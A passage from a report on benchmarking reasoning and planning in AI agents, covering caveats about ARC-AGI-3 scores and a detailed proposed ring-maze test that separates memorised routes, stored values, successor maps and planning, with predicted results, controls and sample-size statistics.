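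Low action counts may also reflect what a model knew before it started. In the same analysis, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. A model that picks a better analogy can work out the rules in fewer actions. People use prior knowledge too, but a model may have seen far more games than any person. When a model solves a level quickly, we can't tell from the action count how much it learned in the game and how much it already knew.

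Hiding the games prevents a model from memorising solutions, but it doesn't prevent a company from training on large numbers of similar games. The Foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier puzzles. In one test, Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Because the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, training on imitations of the public games should help less. Still, several companies' models went from low scores to above 95% within months, and the scores cannot show how much of the improvement came from better general reasoning, better memory or practice on similar games. Testing the same models on new games in a different format would help to separate these causes.

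Even a perfect score is incomplete evidence of model-based behaviour, because the games don't test whether an AI model can revise what it has learned. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and goals and involve no chance. Later levels build on what the player has learned but are not designed to contradict it. A tester could test this ability by disabling a familiar mechanism late in a game, leaving another route to the goal, and counting the actions the model needs to find that route.

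The Standard harness also lets testers check whether a model uses its notes. Astra's notes recorded positions, rules and planned series of moves in shorthand. Since its hidden reasoning does not carry over between moves, a tester could change one rule in the notes and see whether the next move follows the altered rule. This would resemble the experiments that changed the plans inside Sokoban networks, but it would not require access to the model's internal activity.

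## How to build such a test: a worked design

The design below applies the earlier findings to one small family of mazes. It is a proposal that nobody has yet run as an experiment, and its predictions come from calculation. The designer works through six steps:

1. Name the strategies that could earn full marks in training.
2. Build a simple reference agent for each one.
3. Check that the training tasks do not separate them.
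4. Choose test changes that do.
5. Add controls for basic competence.
6. Decide in advance what the agent may learn during the test.

### The maze and its reference agents

This test reduces the lamp maze to a ring of ten squares, numbered clockwise from 0 to 9. The agent starts in the south room, at square 0. The west room is square 2, the north room square 4 and the east room square 7. The lamp is in the north room, 4 steps clockwise from the start or 6 steps anticlockwise. The north room has a door on each side, one between squares 3 and 4 and the other between squares 4 and 5. Each square has its own floor pattern, and the agent sees only the square it is on, so it can't see from square 0 whether a door is shut. The discount factor is 0.9.

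To test memory, the task flashes a red or blue light at the start of each episode, and a gate then holds the agent at square 0 for 5 steps. When the agent reaches the lamp, it has to press the button that matches the colour of the flash to collect the lamp.

Four reference agents each use one of the rival strategies. The first always follows the same memorised route of 5 waits and 4 clockwise steps. The second uses values stored through Q-learning, the third uses a successor map, and the fourth plans by searching a map of the ring for the shortest route. All four can also remember the colour of the flash. *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* compared the last three kinds of agent in a grid version of a mouse arena. Its Q-learning agent had only 944 values to learn, so agents like these take little effort to build and little computing power to run.

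Every agent first moves at random around the ring without the lamp. The successor map comes from this period. The agents then train with the lamp, and the successor map stays fixed until the tests. The agents still move at random in one training episode in ten, so that the stored values cover the whole ring. The neural networks under test follow the same schedule.

Every agent should get the same exploration because it affects later success. In the simulations in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, agents learned to reach a reward faster if their unrewarded exploration had ended at the reward's future location than if they had explored at random or towards the wrong place. The exploration period should therefore not end at a location later used as a test goal.

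The designer should also run each reference agent with a range of learning rates and other settings. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, poor settings could make a suitable agent fail, but no setting let an agent pass a test its method was unsuited to.

### Training conditions

The design varies three features of training, each with a narrow and a broad version.

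| Feature | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Always the lamp | A cup at square 2, the lamp, or a coin at square 6 |
| Layout | Always ten squares | Up to three extra squares on each side of the ring |
| Delay at the gate | Always 5 steps | 2 to 10 steps |

A sign at the start gives the goal and the length of each side. There are eight training conditions, one for each combination of features, all with the same total number of steps. All doors stay open during training.

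The designer then runs the reference agents in all eight conditions. In the narrowest condition, all four agents fetch the lamp by the shortest route every time. A list of moves contains a fixed number of waits, so it stops working when the delay varies. Training alone rules out a memorised route in four of the conditions.

Even a perfect score in the broadest condition is not evidence of planning, because an agent could rely on stored values in all eight conditions. Each side can have 0, 1, 2 or 3 extra squares, which makes 16 layouts, or 48 combinations with three goals, and an agent can learn a separate set of values for each combination. *Model-based spatial navigation in the hippocampus-ventral striatum circuit* similarly argues that adding goals to a table of stored values can reproduce flexible behaviour, but that such an agent would learn much more slowly and would still fail when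 it needed a detour.

### Test changes and predicted results

Agents from all eight conditions take the same five tests on the ten-square ring:

- New start: the agent begins in the east room.
- Moved lamp: the lamp is in the east room.
- Shut door: the door between squares 3 and 4 no longer opens.
- Latent goal: the sign sends the agent to a bell at square 8, which it has passed but never had to reach.
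- Longer delay: the gate stays shut for 20 steps.

Before the moved-lamp and shut-door tests, the agent experiences each change only at the places affected. During this period, a one-way zone like the one in LoCA keeps the agent from walking back to the start.

| Test | Memorised route | Stored values | Successor map | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New start | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
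| Moved lamp | Goes to the north room | Sets off clockwise, fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Shut door | Stops at the door | Sets off clockwise, fails | Sets off clockwise, fails | Succeeds |
| Latent goal | Goes to the lamp | Has no preference | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Longer delay | Fails | Succeeds if it remembers the colour | Succeeds if it remembers the colour | Succeeds if it remembers the colour |

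Each entry in the successor map is the number of times a randomly wandering agent is expected to visit a square, with later visits counted for less (γ = 0.9). For squares 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps away, the entries are 1.49, 0.96, 0.66, 0.50 and 0.45. With a single reward of 1, these are also the values of squares at those distances from the reward. The agent steps to whichever of the two squares next to it has the higher value.

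From the new start at square 7, the agent that memorised the route takes four clockwise steps and ends at square 1, where there is no lamp. The lamp is 3 steps away anticlockwise and 7 clockwise. The agent with stored values goes the right way because its value is 0.9³ = 0.73 for anticlockwise and 0.9⁷ = 0.48 for clockwise. The agent with a successor map also goes the right way, because the anticlockwise neighbouring square is 2 steps from the lamp and has a value of 0.96, while the clockwise one is 4 steps from it and has a value of 0.50. The planner finds the three-step route on its map.

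Moving the lamp to the east room doesn't change the list of moves or the stored values at the start, which are still 0.66 for clockwise and 0.53 for anticlockwise. The agent with the successor map only has to update the reward. The east room is 2 steps from square 9 and 4 steps from square 1, so square 9 now has a value of 0.96 and square 1 has a value of 0.50, and the agent sets off anticlockwise. The planner also goes anticlockwise, because that route is now 3 steps long and the clockwise route is 7.

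In the shut-door test, the agent has pushed the door from square 3 and found that it doesn't open. This changes the stored values and the successor map only for square 3. At the start, the stored values still favour clockwise by 0.66 to 0.53. The successor map gives 0.66 for square 1 and 0.45 for square 9, so it favours clockwise too. An agent using either one walks towards the door and then moves back and forth near it. The planner deletes the connection between squares 3 and 4 and takes the six-step route.

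For the latent goal, the memorised route still leads to the lamp. The agent with stored values has none for the bell, so it has no reason to prefer either direction. The successor map and the planner need only a record of where the bell stands. The map gives square 9 a value of 1.49 and square 1 a value of 0.66, and the planner compares routes of 2 and 8 steps. If the bell stood at square 2, an agent on its usual route to the lamp would pass it and might seem to have sought it out.

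In the longer-delay test, an agent that has memorised a route finishes it while the gate is still shut. For the other agents, the 15 extra steps of waiting multiply the value of both directions by 0.9¹⁵, so the same direction remains the better one. Their success depends only on remembering the colour, so this test measures memory and cannot show whether they plan.

As in LoCA, a successor map that keeps changing during training may do worse than the one in the table, so the designer should also build that version and work out its results separately.

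### Controls for basic competence

The moved lamp, the shut door and the latent goal are three of the four tests that start at square 0, and in all three the correct first step is anticlockwise. An agent that reverses direction whenever it meets something unexpected would pass them all. One control is to shut the door between squares 4 and 5, which isn't on the agent's route, and check that the agent still goes clockwise. Half the agents should also train in a mirror image of the maze, so that a preference for one direction cancels out.

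Another control repeats the shut-door test with a working door. The experimenter puts the agent at square 3, lets it go through the door and returns it to the start. If the agent then sets off the wrong way, the interruption itself has disrupted it. The new-start test also serves as a control, because the last three steps of the detour are the same as the route from the east room.

After the tests, the agent trains on the ring with the door shut. If it never learns the detour, its first failure is little evidence about whether it can plan. Wan and colleagues point out that some agents explore or learn less as training goes on, which can leave them unable to adapt to any change.

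An agent passes a test if it reaches the goal with at most two extra steps in at least 16 of 20 attempts. The whole route is scored because an agent that moves at random gets the first step right half the time but completes the six-step detour within eight steps only 4% of the time. For the longer delay, the agent must instead press the correct button in at least 16 of 20 attempts, which an agent that guesses would do 0.6% of the time.

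Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend reporting the scores of an agent that acts at random and an agent with information the tested agents lack, as context for the other scores. In this design, the better-informed agent could be the reference planner with the change already marked on its map. They also advise starting with an environment so simple that the designer is confident of the outcome. If a reference agent's results don't match the table, the designer has probably made a mistake in the maze, the program or the calculation, and should find it before training any networks.

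### What the agent may learn during the test

Each agent gets the same experience of a change, for example 100 pushes on the shut door, with learning switched on. The experimenter then saves a copy of the agent, switches learning off and starts all 20 attempts from that copy. The agent therefore carries nothing over from one attempt to the next, but it can still remember things within an attempt, such as the colour of the flash.

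The designer also has to decide whether the agent may replay its experience before the test. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, an agent that updated stored values by replaying past steps passed tests with a new reward, a blocked route and a larger reward elsewhere, but failed all of them with too little replay. The shut-door test is therefore worth running both with and without time for replay. An agent that passes only with replay may have revised its stored values before the test instead of looking ahead during it.

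Even a planner can fail if it has not experienced the change. The simulated planners in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* sometimes took poor routes at first in a new layout, because their maps were out of date and they had to explore.

The rules should also cover instructions. As in the test by Warrier and colleagues, the agent may know the type of task in advance, here fetching objects, but the instructions should not mention doors.

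### New values, new combinations and graded changes

Kirk and colleagues describe three ways test tasks can differ from training tasks. Interpolation uses values inside the range seen in training, while extrapolation uses values outside it. Recombination, which they call combinatorial interpolation, combines familiar values that never occurred together in training.

To test interpolation, extrapolation and recombination, the designer leaves gaps in the broad training conditions. Suppose no training episode has a delay of 6 steps, and none combines a delay of 8 or more with more than three extra squares. A delay of 6 then tests interpolation, and a delay of 20 tests extrapolation. A delay of 10 with six extra squares tests recombination, because the agent has seen each in training but never both in the same episode.

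Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation to be easiest when the values have a natural order, as delays do. New combinations of unordered features, such as colours or types of object, should be harder, and extrapolation along an ordered feature harder still. A completely new value of an unordered feature should be hardest. A door that will not open is an example, since every door in training opened. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to handle such values, and suggest that success would require prior knowledge, suitable assumptions built into the agent, or adaptation during the test.

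Few existing environments would suit this design. Of the 52 in the survey, one varied only how the environment responds to actions, as the shut door does, and none varied only the reward.

Testing a series of small changes can reveal more than testing one large change. Suppose the door between squares 3 and 4 still opens, but takes k extra steps. The clockwise route now takes 4 + k steps, and the anticlockwise route still takes 6. A planner should keep going clockwise when k is 1, have no preference when k is 2, and go anticlockwise when k is 3 or more. Agents with stored values or a successor map go clockwise every time, because their values at the start have not changed. An agent that avoids any door that has changed goes anticlockwise even when k is 1. This agent and the planner both go anticlockwise if the door is shut, so the shut-door test alone cannot distinguish them.

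Memory tests also benefit from using a series of delays. Suppose one agent has a 2% chance of forgetting the colour at each step and guesses once it has forgotten. It will press the right button about 91% of the time after 10 steps, 83% after 20 and 72% after 40. Another agent may be perfect up to 10 steps, the longest delay in training, and guess beyond that. Both would fail a single test at 40 steps, but the series shows that the first agent forgets gradually, while the second remembers only over delays no longer than those in training.

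### How many agents to train

In this design, each separately trained agent counts as one result, and its 20 attempts only determine whether it passes. Suppose ten agents each make 100 attempts, and five always succeed while the other five always fail. Treating the attempts as 1,000 independent results gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for the success rate. The correct figure is about 16 points, because only the ten agents are independent.

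Patterson and colleagues compare each trained agent to one rat in a maze experiment. Mazoit and Gonin (2026) likewise explain in *Reduce or not reduce* that three samples from one mouse improve the measurement of that mouse but still count as one animal. *Why2Speak* (2026) also follows this rule, counting each training run as one result when it compares ways of rewarding an agent.

Suppose the designer expects 80% of agents with broad training to pass the shut-door test, compared with 50% of those with narrow training. The usual standard is a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance, called power, of detecting a real one. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give this formula for the number of agents in each group:

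n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. Here p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.5 and their average p̄ = 0.65, so

n = [1.96√0.455 + 0.84√0.41]² / 0.3² = 1.86² / 0.09 ≈ 38.4

The designer therefore needs 39 agents per condition. The formula is an approximation, and a stricter test for small groups would need about 45. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more agents. For 80% against 65%, the formula gives 138 per condition.

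Training 39 agents in each of the eight conditions takes 312 agents. Measuring only the average effect of each feature takes far fewer. With 10 agents per condition, 40 train with one goal and 40 with several, and the same 80 agents can also be divided by layout or by delay. Mazoit and Gonin recommend combined designs like this to reduce the number of animals used in experiments. But detecting an interaction between features, such as varied layouts helping only when there are several goals, takes about four times as many agents as detecting an average effect of the same size.

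A handful of agents is too few for a reliable test. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of tasks for training agents safely, the margin of error in an agent's average score fell from about 90% of the average with two training runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, three runs gave a narrower margin than 20 did, because the first few happened to have similar scores. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of agents trained with one common method did very badly on a simple task, so a sample of ten would include none of them 60% of the time.

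Detecting small gains in average score also takes many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates from its own results that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 100 training runs per condition, while detecting one of 5 points takes 16. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) recommends only about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement, but these are repeated evaluations of an existing agent. They show how reliably that agent performs, not whether training another one would give the same result.

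### Analysing and reporting the results

The designer should name one main comparison in advance, such as the effect of varied layouts on the shut-door test. Five tests and three training features make 15 comparisons, and at the 5% level there is a good chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Dividing the 5% threshold by 15 corrects for this but raises the number of agents per group from 39 to 71. The designer should also fix the number of agents beforehand. Mazoit and Gonin warn against adding subjects until a difference becomes significant.

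Pairing agents can make a comparison more precise. For example, two networks in different conditions can start with the same weights and the same sequence of flashes. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random numbers for the agent and the environment, so that a change in one doesn't alter the other. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) pairs its agents by using the same 50 seeds for every version of its method. It also gives an uncertainty range for the share of agents that succeed, which is 92.9% to 100% if all 50 do. In the ring, a result of 31 passes out of 39 would have a range of about 64% to 89%.

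The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that results are often skewed, which makes the simplest formulas for the uncertainty of an average score unreliable. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results many times and measuring how much the average varies, are often better. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) compares statistical tests by how often they give false positives and miss real differences at various sample sizes.

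Reports should include every agent and show which combination of tests each one passed. If half the agents plan and half rely on stored values, the group's average pass rate will be 50% on both the moved-lamp test and the shut-door test. A group in which every agent passes each test half the time would have the same averages. Some researchers average only the middle half of their results to limit the influence of extreme scores. Patterson and colleagues warn that this can hide serious failures, and in these tests the agents that fail may be the most interesting.

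### Working through an ambiguous result

Suppose 35 of 40 agents with broad training pass the moved-lamp and latent-goal tests, but only 6 pass the shut-door test. The agents that fail it do well on the controls and can learn the detour with practice. These results match the prediction in the table for a successor map, but a planner with an outdated model could produce them too.

For example, an agent may have stored 900 occasions in training when the door opened and 100 test pushes when it did not. A model that weighs these equally gives the door a 90% chance of opening at each push. If a push fails, the agent can try again, so with chance p of opening, the clockwise route is worth

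0.9³ × 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

This is 0.65 for p = 0.9, compared with 0.53 for the anticlockwise route. The planner therefore goes clockwise, and will keep doing so until p falls below about 0.3, which would take more than 2,100 failed pushes.

A follow-up test can separate the two explanations without shutting any doors. The experimenter removes the lamp and puts a prize worth 1 at square 2 and a prize worth 2 at square 6. The agent has experienced each prize nearby, and taking either one ends the episode. A planner compares 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 for going clockwise with 0.9⁴ × 2 = 1.31 for going anticlockwise, and heads anticlockwise to the larger prize.

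The successor map adds up expected visits to both prizes, as if the agent would keep wandering after taking one. It gives square 1 a value of 1.49 + 2 × 0.45 = 2.38 (calculated before rounding) and square 9 a value of 0.66 + 2 × 0.66 = 1.97, so the agent goes clockwise to the smaller prize.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses a similar test, with a larger reward in a place the agent's old policy avoided. It also describes an agent that recalculates its successor map from a model before each choice but assumes it will keep following its old policy. That agent finds the detour around a blocked route but misses the larger reward, so the two-prize test is useful even for agents that pass the shut-door test.

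A planner that looks only three steps ahead would also miss the larger prize. To check for this, the experimenter first offers the larger prize alone. An agent with a successor map and a planner that looks far enough ahead both go anticlockwise to it, but the short-sighted planner has no reason to choose that direction.

If the 35 agents reach the larger prize when it is alone but choose the smaller one when both are present, the successor map is the better explanation. If they choose the larger prize both times, they were probably planning with an outdated view of the door. The experimenter can check this by removing the old door openings from the agents' stored experience and repeating the shut-door test. If the explanation is right, the agents should take the detour on their first attempt.
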